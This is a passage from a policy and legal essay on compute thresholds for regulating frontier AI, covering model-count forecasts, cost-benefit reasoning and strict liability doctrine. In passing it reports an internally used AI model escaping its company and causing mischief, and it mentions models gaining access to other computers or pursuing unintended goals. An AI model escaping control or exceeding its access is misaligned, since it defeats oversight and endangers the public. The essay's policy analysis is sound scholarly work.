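California's definition of catastrophic risk makes no such comparison. A model that could help someone kill 50 people is just as dangerous when a rival's model could help kill more. As algorithms improve, developers can build equally dangerous models with less compute, so a fixed threshold becomes too high to identify them. Heim and Koessler consider this a reason to lower thresholds. Their reasons to raise them include evidence that models of a certain size pose little risk, and the growing number of small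 companies that can reach a fixed threshold. Much of the disagreement about where to put the threshold therefore seems to be about whether the law should cover the leading models or all models above some level of danger.

### How many models exceed the thresholds

By about the middle of 2025, Epoch had identified 33 publicly known models that it believed were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. It thought another 22 had probably used less, but could not rule out that they had reached that amount. Twelve developers made the 33 models, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. Only xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had estimates above 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch labels the second estimate speculative.

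That count is well over a year old, and the number has probably grown a lot since. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A model is "notable" if it is state of the art, highly cited, widely used, expensive to train or historically important.

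For its projection, Epoch first estimates the compute used in the largest training run of each future year, based on the money invested in hardware, the computing speed each dollar buys and the length of the run. It then takes the past distribution of models' training compute relative to the largest run and adjusts it for the number of models it expects near the top. Finally, it estimates how many notable models developers will release that year, draws that many from the distribution and counts those above the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) takes a similar approach and also uses Epoch's data, so the two forecasts are not independent.

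Epoch's forecasts for the number of notable models above 10^26 vary widely with investment. If investment levels off after the data centres now under construction, with only one or two developers continuing to spend at that level, there would be about 10 such models by 2027 and 61 by 2030. If investment booms and spreads among many companies, there would be about 80 by 2027 and 528 by 2030. For the lower European threshold, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models by the end of 2028. Epoch's totals leave out secret models, many minor ones, and new versions that developers make by further training an existing model, so a regulator might have to deal with more.

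The number of covered models rises so fast because the threshold is fixed while training runs grow. In Epoch's central projection, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, so a threshold equal to the largest run in one year would be about 1/450 of the largest run four years later. When President Biden's order adopted a threshold of 10^26 operations in 2023, no known model had used that much compute, and the first in Epoch's data, Grok-3, came out in February 2025. That threshold could cover hundreds of models by 2030, although the number of developers covered will grow more slowly if the big companies keep releasing several models each.

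A threshold could instead rise with the compute used in the largest training run. Epoch expects about 11 notable models in 2030 to use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run, with a range from 3 to 56. A law with that threshold would cover a small group indefinitely. But a developer could not be sure of its obligations without knowing how much compute its rivals were using, and the law would stop covering a dangerous model as soon as others built much larger ones.

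### Whether the EU will update its figure

Article 51 requires the European Commission to amend the EU's figure "when necessary" to keep up with the state of the art, including improvements in algorithms and hardware. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that does not require passing a new law. The Commission's published consolidated text, which includes the amendments of July 2026, still sets the figure at 10^25.

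The Commission has been considering a change since at least July 2025, when Bertuzzi (2025), a reporter for the regulatory news service MLex, wrote that officials would brief member states in September on plans to update the threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher one to reduce the burden on their own companies. The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision together with a way for developers to rebut the classification. The Commission's internal priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI Act* that by April the Commission still had not committed to a change, even though tens of models were about to exceed the existing threshold.

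France might care because a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have excluded two models from the French company Mistral. Epoch estimates that they used 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. But multiplying the threshold by ten would have been a crude correction too, because it would also have excluded OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a significant model when it came out. Epoch estimates that GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

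Developers have a stronger fairness objection when everyone agrees that a threshold is out of date and the officials who can change it do not. They have little reason to complain about an imperfect threshold if legislators made a reasonable estimate and review it regularly.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

Suppose a duty costs a developer C and removes a share r of the risk that its model will cause a harm of size H. If p is the chance of that harm without the duty, the duty prevents an expected loss of p × r × H. It is worth its cost when

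p × r × H > C, or p > C / (r × H)

Take C = $5 million, r = 20 per cent and H = $1 billion, the amount of property damage in California's definition of catastrophic risk. The break-even chance is 5 million ÷ (0.2 × 1 billion) = 2.5 per cent, or one in 40. These numbers are only illustrative, and the answer depends heavily on them:

| Cost of the duty (C) | Share of risk removed (r) | Harm (H) | Break-even chance of harm |
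|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 20% | $1 billion | 2.5% |
| $20 million | 20% | $1 billion | 10% |
| $5 million | 5% | $1 billion | 10% |
| $5 million | 20% | $100 billion | 0.025% |
| $50,000 | 1% | $1 billion | 0.5% |

The last row might describe a duty to publish a short report, which does little for safety but costs almost nothing. The size of the harm matters most for the expensive duties. Someone who worries about a $100 billion disaster can justify a $5 million precaution if the chance of disaster is at least 1 in 4,000, but someone who thinks $1 billion is the worst plausible case needs a chance of at least 1 in 40.

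The cost is also uncertain. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay from an AI-policy newsletter, calls tests for dangerous capabilities "expensive and time-consuming" but does not give a price. Anthropic's chief executive has said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If it cost $30 million, a $5 million duty would have added a sixth to that. The same $5 million would be negligible for a company building a $200 billion computing cluster, as the leading company does by 2030 in Epoch's central projection. But the price of a 10^26 training run keeps falling, so smaller companies will reach a fixed threshold later, and the same duty will take up a larger share of their budgets.

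The growing number of models also affects whether a compute threshold is worth its cost. Suppose ten models exceed the threshold, and five of them each have a 5 per cent chance of causing a $1 billion loss. Duties that cost $5 million per model and remove 20 per cent of the risk would cost $50 million in total and prevent an expected $50 million of harm, so they would break even. If 235 models exceed the threshold, as in Epoch's central projection for 2030, and still only five are dangerous, the benefit is the same but the cost is nearly $1.2 billion. But better algorithms could make many of the other 230 dangerous too. If all 235 had a 5 per cent chance of causing the loss, the duties would prevent an expected $2.35 billion of harm, twice their cost, so a forecast of how many models will exceed a threshold doesn't by itself show that the threshold will be wasteful.

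Even a favourable result would not settle whether the duties are fair, because the calculation offsets costs to developers against benefits to the public. If each model had a one-in-40 chance of causing harm, about 39 of every 40 developers would have paid $5 million to make a model safer when it would never have hurt anyone.

### Judging a model by its class

Frederick Schauer, an American legal philosopher, defended this kind of reasoning in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). One example is the US rule that made airline pilots retire at 60. Sudden illness and slower reactions become more common with age, so the generalisation is sound, even though many pilots of 61 fly perfectly well and the rule is hard on them. Schauer contrasts sound generalisations with spurious ones, such as those of astrology, where the class has no real connection with the trait. He thinks people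 are too quick to assume that judging an individual by a sound generalisation is always unjust.

Training compute passes Schauer's test of soundness, because models above 10^26 FLOP are more likely to be dangerous than models in general. But he thinks even a sound generalisation about race may be wrong to use, partly because people tend to rely on race far more than the evidence supports, and partly because the people it picks out have a history of being excluded. Neither concern applies much to companies with enormous training runs. These companies also choose to exceed the threshold, unlike people who reach an age limit of 60.

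Schauer also observes that tests of individual cases depend on generalisations. A doctor who grounds a pilot after a heart scan is predicting what will happen to this pilot from what happened to others with similar scans. Likewise, someone who tests a model for dangerous capabilities infers what it would do in the world from what it did in the test. So the choice is between a cruder and a finer generalisation, and how fair it is to use the cruder one depends on how burdensome the finer one would be.

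If nobody could have told the 40 models apart, each had a one-in-40 chance of causing harm on the evidence available, and it seems fair to ask every developer to take precautions. If a test could have identified the dangerous model, the law is making the other 39 developers pay for precautions because officials did not test the models. The objection is then much stronger, especially if the test costs less than the precautions.

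In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the Harvard economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow considered when it is worth looking at individual cases. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, settles in advance what people may do, while a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, leaves a court to decide afterwards. Rules take more work to write, because somebody has to determine the right number, but less work to apply. They therefore make most sense for situations that come up often, while standards suit rare and varied ones. On this analysis, a compute threshold is a sensible way to sort through the thousands of models that developers release. It is less clearly suited to deciding what precautions a dozen leading developers should take, since officials could examine each of them.

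Kaplow also warns against assuming that rules must be simpler than standards, since a rule can take account of many facts and a standard can be applied crudely. Legislators could therefore answer the objection that 10^25 is a blunt measure by writing a more complicated rule, combining compute with test scores or numbers of users, rather than by moving to case-by-case judgment.

Even a better rule would sometimes treat equally capable models differently. Imagine two models with the same abilities, one trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and the other, by a more efficient method, with 8 × 10^24. In the EU, the presumption applies only to the first. The second still counts as a systemic-risk model if technical evaluation shows that it has high-impact capabilities, so in principle the law treats the two alike except in what someone has to prove. The American state laws have no equivalent test, so a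 developer that used 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP has duties and compliance costs that a rival with an equally capable model trained with 9 × 10^25 does not.

This is unfair to the first developer in one respect, but that doesn't mean the first developer should be exempt. The law should cover both developers if both models are dangerous, and neither if both are harmless. Either outcome would treat them equally, so the first developer still needs a separate argument that its own model does not warrant the duty. The difference in treatment is easiest to justify before anyone has tested the models, when compute may be the best evidence available.

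### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of thresholds mostly accept that compute is a poor basis for a final judgment of danger. Transformer's essay, written in autumn 2024 after Governor Newsom questioned the value of thresholds, proposes a two-stage process. Developers would test every model above the threshold for dangerous capabilities, and regulators would impose restrictions only on the basis of the results. The threshold might start between the compute used for GPT-4 and that expected for its successor. If tests found nothing dangerous at that level, regulators would raise the threshold.

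One argument for this process is that it is fairer to small companies. Without a filter, developers would have to test every new model, including thousands that plainly pose no such risk, and according to Transformer, the expense would ruin many start-ups. A compute threshold spares them that expense, and the companies that still have to test can usually afford it. Heim and Koessler similarly want compute to determine who notifies the regulator and who assesses risks, and the results of those assessments to determine which safeguards are required.

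*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of 166 specialists surveyed in late 2024. They disagreed about what role compute thresholds should have, but widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system poses an unacceptable risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by the expert group that Newsom appointed after vetoing SB 1047, takes a similar position. It calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advises legislators to provide for changing the metric as well as the threshold value.

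Transformer's argument depends on the threshold rising over time so that the duties apply to only a handful of companies. If the threshold stays fixed and Epoch's central projection is right, the duties will apply to more and more of the companies it was meant to exempt. California's annual review of its definitions could prevent this, but only if the legislature acts on the recommendations.

The filter also has to lead to a second stage that can change a developer's duties. Under the state laws, a large developer has the same duties even after a reassuring result. Heim and Koessler would let regulators require some safeguards based on compute alone, as a precaution, but only if regulators can remove them later when they prove unnecessary. The first-filter defence is therefore convincing for duties to notify and to test, but much less so for costly safeguards that stay in force even when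 there is good evidence that a model does not need them.

The limited reliability of evidence about a model's capabilities is a problem for both critics and defenders of compute-based presumptions. Schuett and colleagues' respondents said that current tests are limited and that companies might understate risks, deliberately or not. Capability tests come closer than compute to measuring what matters, but a developer with an interest in the result could more easily get a misleading test score than hide a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

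## Why the law makes some activities liable without fault

A compute threshold gives a careful developer the same duties as a careless one. Strict liability, a much older rule in tort law, also applies regardless of care, and it can cost people far more than paperwork does. For example, a contractor who cracks a neighbour's wall by blasting must pay for the damage even if nobody could have done the blasting better. Courts reserve strict liability for a few kinds of activity. Judges and scholars have given several reasons for making blameless people pay, and some of those reasons might also justify placing duties on blameless developers.

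### From a Lancashire reservoir to the Restatements

The modern rule comes from *Rylands v Fletcher*, which the House of Lords decided in 1868. Two mill owners had a reservoir built near a coal mine in Lancashire. The water broke through into an abandoned shaft under their land and flooded the mine. The engineers and builders had been careless, but they were independent contractors, so the mill owners were not legally responsible for their negligence.

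The mill owners lost anyway. At an earlier stage of *Rylands v Fletcher*, Mr Justice Blackburn held that anyone who brings onto their land something likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". The House of Lords agreed, and Lord Cairns stressed that a reservoir was a "non-natural" use of the land. Lord Cranworth said the owner is responsible "however careful he may have been", as quoted in E-Law Resources' case note *Rylands v Fletcher*. According to a later judgment published by judy.legal, the judges must have had burst reservoirs in mind. Cairns had advised on compensation after a reservoir burst in 1864.

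In the United States, the rule became strict liability for "abnormally dangerous activities". The American Law Institute sets it out in its Restatements, which summarise judge-made law and which courts often follow. Open Casebook's *Modern Strict Liability*, a set of teaching materials, reprints the main provisions. Under section 519 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a person who carries on such an activity is liable for the harm it causes despite having taken "the utmost care". Section 520 lists six factors for a court to consider:

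1. whether there is a high degree of risk of some harm to other people or their property;
2. how likely it is that the harm will be great;
3. whether reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk;
4. how far the activity is from being a matter of common usage;
5. whether the activity is inappropriate to the place;
6. how far its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

A New York case of 1822 fits all six factors. A balloonist came down by accident in a vegetable garden in the city, and the court made him pay for the vegetables trampled by the crowd that rushed to rescue him. He had not been careless, because nobody at the time could steer a balloon to a chosen spot. But he could have killed someone, few people flew balloons, he had chosen to fly over a crowded city, and the public gained little from his hobby.

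Section 20 of the Restatement (Third), published in 2010, replaces the six factors with two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Under the older test, a defendant could argue that its activity was too valuable to count as abnormally dangerous, but the newer test does not list value as a separate consideration.

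Strict liability covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous, so a contractor whose dynamite truck runs over someone's foot is liable only if the driver was careless. Blackburn thought an act of God might excuse the landowner, but the American rule is harsher. Under section 522 of the Restatement (Second), the defendant remains liable even when an unexpected natural force or a stranger's reckless act contributed to the harm.

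### Dynamite and wild animals

New York was late to adopt strict liability for blasting. From 1893 its courts required proof of negligence unless the blast had thrown debris onto the plaintiff's property. In November 1962, contractors digging a tunnel for New York City set off 194 sticks of dynamite 125 feet from Ann Spano's garage in Brooklyn. Spano and the owner of a car inside the garage sued over the damage, and neither tried to show at trial that the contractors had been careless.

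In *Spano v. Perini* (1969), the state's highest court abandoned the old rule. The judges of 1893 had worried about preventing landowners from improving their property. But Spano was asking only for payment for the damage, not for an end to the blasting, and the court saw no reason why she should bear that cost instead of the people who had chosen to blast. She still had to prove that the blast caused the damage. The contractors' expert blamed poor maintenance, and the court sent that dispute back to a lower court.

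Owners of wild animals are also strictly liable for the physical harm the animals do. The Restatement (Third) defines a wild animal as one that belongs to a category of animals that people have not generally domesticated and that are likely to injure someone unless restrained. A tiger's owner therefore cannot avoid liability by proving that this tiger had always been gentle. Owners of dogs or sheep, by contrast, are strictly liable only if they had reason to know that the particular animal was unusually dangerous for its kind.

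In 2012 a ram knocked down Jay Rhodes, an 82-year-old farmer in Washington State, and kept butting him until a neighbour distracted it. He had five broken ribs, among other injuries, and spent 16 days in hospital. The ram belonged to a friend, whom Rhodes refused to accuse of negligence. He instead asked the court to make owners strictly liable for injuries caused by any ram, because everyone knows rams are dangerous. In *Rhodes v. MacHugh* (2015), the court declined. It reasoned that rams have always been a normal part of farming, that the temper that makes them dangerous goes with their usefulness for breeding, and that their owners already have to take greater precautions than the owners of ewes.

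The rule about tigers resembles a compute threshold because it applies to every member of a class, even when there is evidence that a particular member is harmless. The ram case shows that courts are reluctant to create new classes of this kind, even when they accept that the members are more dangerous than average.

### Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid

The best-known decision on the limits of strict liability is *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), which Sykes (2007) describes as standard in torts courses. The opinion is by Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge in Chicago and a leading advocate of applying economics to law.

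In January 1979, the chemical manufacturer American Cyanamid loaded 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile into a leased railway tank car in Louisiana, bound for New Jersey. Acrylonitrile is a flammable, toxic liquid used to make plastics and acrylic fibres. A week later, at a switching yard just south of Chicago, workers saw it gushing from an outlet with a broken lid at the bottom of the car. It took two hours to stop the leak. The trial judge, Moran, wrote in *Memorandum and Order* that 2,000 to 4,000 gallons spilled, forcing about 3,000 people to leave the area temporarily. The switching railway spent $981,022.75 on a clean-up ordered by the state and sued Cyanamid for the money.

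The railway argued that Cyanamid had been negligent and that it was strictly liable in any case. Moran accepted the second argument. ELR's *Indiana Harbor Belt R.R. v. American Cyanamid Co* (1987) summarises the ruling as finding that people lived beside the yard and that the chemical was so dangerous that shipping it created a great risk of serious harm, even if a spill was unlikely.

Posner reversed this ruling, starting with the third factor, whether care can eliminate the risk. Negligence is the normal rule for accidents, and where care can prevent an accident, liability for carelessness gives people enough reason to be careful. Acrylonitrile does not eat through a properly maintained tank car. Somebody had failed to maintain or inspect this one, whether the railway that brought it north, the switching railway itself, the company that leased out the car or Cyanamid. Nothing in the record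 suggested that a well-maintained car posed more than a negligible danger.

He also doubted that strict liability would do any good by moving the chemical away from cities. Railway lines meet in cities, and a detour can be longer or use worse track, which makes an accident more likely. A manufacturer is also poorly placed to plan railway routes. Acrylonitrile ranked only 53rd in hazard among the 125 hazardous materials that American railways carried in the largest volumes, and the railway's lawyer conceded that her argument would make shippers strictly liable for the 52 more hazardous ones as well.

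The railway also emphasized how dangerous the chemical was. Posner replied that abnormal danger is a property of activities, not substances. A manufacturer is not engaged in an abnormally dangerous activity merely because its product becomes dangerous in other people's hands, even if the danger is foreseeable. When the railway's lawyer pointed out that Cyanamid was huge and her client small, Posner replied, "Well, so what?" He sent the case back so the negligence claim could proceed.

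Courts took the case to mean that negligence law should deal with dangers that come from carelessness, and strict liability with the danger that remains when everybody is careful. In *Why Indiana Harbor Is the Worst Torts Decision in American History*, Bogus (2023) argues that Posner's reasoning was deeply flawed and has discouraged courts from applying strict liability even to businesses that impose high risks on others.

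This complaint has some merit. Even when care could have prevented an accident, the victim may be unable to show who was careless, and at least four companies had some responsibility for this tank car. Posner accepted that this problem might justify strict liability where an accident destroys the evidence, as when a petrol tanker explodes, but said that this had not happened here. He also said the chemical industry was exaggerating when it warned of "devastating" costs. If care prevents nearly all spills, strict liability for the rest would add little to insurance costs. That is a fair point against the industry, but it also weakens the case for denying the railway strict liability.

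### Why a careful person might have to pay

In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, the American legal scholar George Fletcher (1972) explains strict liability in terms of fairness. He argues that victims have a right to compensation when they are injured by a "nonreciprocal" risk, one that is greater than the risks they impose in return and different in kind. People on the ground do nothing to endanger the aircraft overhead, so the owner of a plane that crashes into a house is strictly liable. Two pilots flying near each other create the same risk for each other, so a pilot who survives a collision has to prove that the other was negligent. Similarly, Fletcher thinks the mine owner in *Rylands* would have lost in textile country, where everybody had a reservoir.

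This rests on the idea that everyone has a right to roughly the same security from risk. Someone who imposes more than their share of risk must compensate the people they injure, but Fletcher does not think this entitles anyone to stop the activity or punish them. He also allows excuses, such as being unable to anticipate the harm. When blasting in Utah frightened mother mink on a nearby farm into killing 230 of their young, the court refused to hold the blasters liable, and Fletcher thinks this was because they could not have foreseen it.

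Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, objects that reciprocity can't settle the matter because two other considerations override it, namely who could have avoided the risk and who benefits from the activity. Someone who knowingly builds a house beside an existing quarry and accepts a yearly payment from it seems to have a weaker claim for a cracked wall than other neighbors do, even though the blasting imposes an equally one-sided risk on all of them. Posner similarly compared living next to the switching yard to building a home between the runways at O'Hare airport. Reciprocity predicts well which activities the courts will single out, but it probably doesn't fully explain why singling them out is fair.

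Gregory Keating, another American legal scholar, argues in *Distributive and Corrective Justice in the Tort Law of Accidents* (2000) that those who gain from a risky activity should also pay for the harm it causes. Nearly everyone benefits from having petrol delivered by road, so it is reasonable for people to put up with tankers that occasionally explode. But it would be unfair to leave the whole loss with the few people whom an explosion injures while the tanker companies profit, so the practice is acceptable to everyone only if those people are compensated.

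Some judges have reasoned similarly about employers. In *Bushey v. United States* (1968), a drunken sailor returning from shore leave turned some wheels on a dry dock and partly sank it, along with his ship. Judge Henry Friendly based the government's liability on a "deeply rooted sentiment" that an enterprise cannot justly disclaim responsibility for accidents characteristic of its activities. He doubted that making the government pay would prevent such accidents, and did not think a defendant should be liable merely because it could afford the damages.

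The benefits often spread well beyond the business, which is a difficulty for Keating. The contractors in *Spano* were working for the city's water board, so others also gained from the tunnel. Keating answers that a liable business passes the cost on to everyone who benefits. This works for paying customers, but a business cannot charge people who benefit without buying anything. Such benefits are one reason Ramakrishnan prefers negligence for AI developers.

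The economic argument concerns how much of an activity people do, as opposed to how carefully they do it. Suppose a contractor can demolish a building with dynamite or a wrecking ball. Let B be what the contractor saves by using dynamite, after paying for all reasonable precautions, and let L be the damage that neighbours can still expect. Dynamite is worth using only if

B > L

Under negligence law, a careful contractor pays none of L and so uses dynamite whenever B is above zero. Under strict liability, the contractor pays L and uses dynamite only when B exceeds it. If B is $10,000 and L is $15,000, the contractor blasts under negligence law, which costs the neighbours more than it saves the contractor, but chooses the wrecking ball under strict liability. If B rises to $20,000, the contractor blasts under either rule, but the neighbours are compensated only under strict liability.

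This explains why Posner cared so much about rerouting. If the railways had no better way to move the chemical, strict liability would change who paid without changing what anyone did. The argument is less clear about why the activity should have to be uncommon. A careful driver also leaves some risk for others on every trip, so driving has an L too. Posner suggests that if an activity is very common, either its dangers are probably not great or people have learned to control them. Shavell (2018), an economist whose earlier work Posner cites, considers the two requirements separately and sees merit in requiring danger.

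### Payment without wrongdoing

Many philosophers of tort law object that strict liability makes people pay even when they have done nothing wrong. They see tort law as corrective justice, which requires people to repair the wrongs they have done. A contractor who blasts with perfect care has done no wrong, so if the blast cracks a neighbor's wall, on this view the damage is a misfortune, and the contractor has no more reason to pay for it than a passer-by does.

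Unlike an earthquake, the blasting was something the contractor chose to do and expected to gain from, which is a reason to treat the contractor differently from the passer-by. The objection also overlooks the neighbour, who is at least as innocent as the contractor. Repairing the wall costs the same whoever pays, so if the law refuses compensation, the blameless neighbour has to pay instead.

Another reply is that the wrong lies in failing to pay. Keating calls this "conditional fault," a term he borrows from the legal scholar Robert Keeton. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation* (1910), a captain kept his ship tied to someone else's dock during a two-day storm, when it would have been foolhardy to put to sea. The ship did $500 of damage to the dock. The Minnesota Supreme Court agreed that the captain had acted reasonably but still required payment. On this view, it would have been wrong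 to save the ship by damaging the dock and then leave the dock's owner to pay for the repairs.

This reply is convincing about the dock, because the captain deliberately used another person's property. It is less convincing about accidents, because failing to pay for damage is wrong only if one owes the money, and the objectors dispute that one does. The reply therefore has to draw on Fletcher or Keating to explain why the cost belongs to the person who took the risk. With that explanation, it is fair to describe strict liability as a debt rather than a finding of guilt.

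### Liability after harm and duties before it

Strict liability applies only after someone has suffered harm and proved what caused it, but then care is no defence. A contractor who followed every safety manual must still pay for a wall the work damaged. A compute-based duty applies before any harm occurs, but a developer can meet it in full by doing what the statute requires. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that publishes its framework, follows it and reports incidents on time will owe no penalty even after a disaster.

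Strict liability is therefore a much heavier burden than the compute-based duty for a company that causes serious harm, since it would have to pay for all the damage. The duty is heavier for a company that never harms anyone, because it would never owe damages under strict liability. Before a company knows whether it will cause harm, the comparison depends on the chance of harm, its size and how much the company has to lose. The figures below are illustrative. They reuse the $5 million duty from the earlier cost calculation and assume that victims can prove causation.

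| Chance of causing the harm | Size of harm | Company's assets | Expected cost of strict liability | Cost of the duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 40 | $1 billion | $10 billion | $25 million | $5 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | $10 billion | $1 million | $5 million |
| 1 in 40 | $1 billion | $200 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 billion | $10 billion | $10 million | $5 million |

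In the last two rows, the company cannot pay for all the harm, so its expected cost is well below the expected harm to the public ($25 million and $100 million respectively). van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, give this as a reason to regulate in advance, because the threat of damages cannot make a company take proper care to avoid harms larger than it could pay for. They also point out that victims may be unable to prove causation. Someone whose bank login is stolen with the help of AI may never learn that AI was involved.

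Developers may also face both regulation and liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that, unless a legislature has decided otherwise, courts usually treat compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability. Courts also treat a breach as strong evidence of negligence. A company that had met all its compute-based duties could still have to pay damages if it had been careless. If a court ever held that developing frontier AI was abnormally dangerous, the company could have to pay even if it had been careful.

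Defenders of compute-based duties cannot justify them just by pointing to strict liability. The law can fairly make a careful contractor pay for a whole building, which is a heavier burden than making a careful developer publish a report, but the contractor owes damages only if the blasting causes harm. Compute-based duties cost developers money even when their models are harmless.

In practice the contrast is less sharp, because businesses that face strict liability buy insurance and pay premiums even in years without accidents. American nuclear law goes further. *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (Henson, 2024) describes the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires every nuclear operator to carry insurance. If an accident costs more than the first layer of insurance covers, every licensed operator must pay a share, up to a limit, even if it had nothing to do with the accident.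 Congress has made blameless companies pay because they belong to a dangerous industry. But it did so for one named technology, and operators owe the shared charge only after an accident.

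## Whether developing a frontier AI model is abnormally dangerous

Congress passed a statute requiring nuclear operators to share the cost of accidents. No such statute exists for frontier AI, and according to Ramakrishnan, ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to its developers today. A court could make them strictly liable by ruling that developing a frontier model is an abnormally dangerous activity.

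The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares frontier AI developers to a neighbour whose blasting or pet tiger injures someone. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he argued that the price of access to a model leaves out the risk to people other than the customer, and that strict liability would make developers take that risk into account. Developers would also have to work out for themselves how to reduce the risk. Weil considers this an advantage over regulation because he doubts that the government knows how to make a model safe.

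### Training, internal use and release

Developing a frontier model includes training it, using it inside the company and releasing it to others. Posner held that abnormal danger is a property of activities, not substances, so a plaintiff would have to say which of these activities was abnormally dangerous.

Training is the activity least likely to count as abnormally dangerous, because a training run is computation in a data centre and hurts nobody directly. It could lead to harm if a thief copied the model's weights, or if the model gained access to other computers during training. Both would be security failures, and care can prevent most of those, though perhaps no company could keep out a hostile government.

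Companies also use their best models internally, mainly to speed up AI research. Ramakrishnan reports the first known case of such a model escaping from a frontier company and causing mischief outside it. This resembles *Rylands* quite closely, because the company keeps something on its own premises for its own purposes and it escapes without any action by a customer or criminal.

Someone else's decision usually comes between a model's release and any harm it causes. American courts have generally refused to hold people strictly liable for selling dangerous things, as opposed to using them. The Restatement (Third) says that the danger of guns lies in their improper use, not their sale. Weil's approach would require a judge to look at each company separately. If one company trains a model, another fine-tunes it and a third sells it, each would be strictly liable only if its own step was abnormally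 dangerous, and negligence law would cover the others.

### Common usage

An activity in common usage does not qualify as abnormally dangerous under the Restatement (Third). Weil thinks that training and deploying frontier models are clearly not in common usage, "given the enormous computational resource requirements". The common-law argument therefore uses compute directly, but as evidence that few companies train and deploy these models, not that doing so is risky.

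Ramakrishnan expects the argument to weaken as dangerous capabilities spread, and cites a prediction by an Anthropic co-founder in April 2026 that Chinese open models would match his company's best hacking model within eighteen months. This seems to apply more to using such models than to training them. Under the Restatement (Second), the test is whether many people in the community carry on the activity, and a few dozen companies are not many. But a court could also consider how far the activity reaches. Most people would call electric power common, even though a single company may run a city's electricity network.

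Henson would drop the common-usage requirement for AI. Society may reasonably tolerate familiar risks, but she doubts that people have accepted the risks of AI when they often don't know they are dealing with it. In one survey, only 30 per cent of Americans could identify all six everyday uses of AI they were asked about. She also points out that the Restatement (Second) makes aircraft operators strictly liable for damage on the ground, even though flying is common.

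The requirement is odd in this setting anyway. If hundreds of companies could train dangerous models, the public would be in more danger than it is now, but strict liability would be less likely to apply.

### Risk that remains despite care

The harder question is whether a highly significant risk remains when a developer takes reasonable care. Weil believes the evidence on catastrophic misuse and misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend) suggests that it does, but he expects this to be controversial. He says that treating any software project as abnormally dangerous would be "a substantial doctrinal innovation", and that courts applying existing law mechanically would probably not do it. When a writer on an online forum read him as accepting that AI was "super unlikely" to meet the legal definition, Weil objected. He thinks judges should extend the category to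 AI if the arguments about extinction persuade them, because the reasons for having the category apply.

Reasonable care is hard to define for frontier AI developers. A contractor who blasts rock can follow practices that the trade has refined for over a century, but nobody yet knows how to make a frontier model reliably safe. In a 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan criticises, Weil argues that negligence law fails as a result. Courts ask which extra precaution the defendant should have taken, and there may be none if a model does something that current science can neither predict nor prevent.

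Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be the careless act. Lord Reid, a judge in the House of Lords, said of cricket in 1951 that if people cannot play on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. Similarly, a drug company is negligent if it sells a drug that it should know is too harmful for anyone to take. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers have instead said that they took reasonable precautions, and arguing that the danger was unavoidable might well provoke a jury into awarding punitive damages.

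This seems right, and it narrows the disagreement. If a model's remaining risk outweighs its benefits, releasing it is negligent and the victims can already sue. Strict liability makes a difference when releasing the model was reasonable on balance but the remaining risk was large. Such a developer is like the contractors in *Spano*, who were digging a tunnel the city wanted. Fletcher's and Keating's arguments for paying the victims apply equally to the developer.

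Henson would go further and add a new factor to the test, the inability to foresee the harm even with reasonable care. She describes an AI system that could tell patients' race from X-rays although nobody had trained it to and its designers could not explain how. This factor is in tension with fairness, since Fletcher treated unforeseeable harm as an excuse. Distinguishing the risk from the mechanism could reduce this tension. A developer may have every reason to expect that a powerful model will do some kind of serious damage without knowing how, and the Restatement (Third) requires only that the risk be foreseeable.

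### Henson's hospital algorithm

Henson applies the six factors of the Restatement (Second) to a program that hospitals use to choose patients for extra care, not to a frontier model. The program predicted how much patients would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. Black patients had spent less on healthcare for reasons such as poorer access, so the program passed over many who were sicker than the white patients it selected. A 2019 study found that removing this bias would raise the proportion of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

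She concludes that three of the factors favour strict liability, because the risk of harm is high, the harm would be severe and care cannot eliminate the risk. The other three mostly weigh against it, because hospitals commonly use such programs, a hospital is the right place for them and they are valuable when they work.

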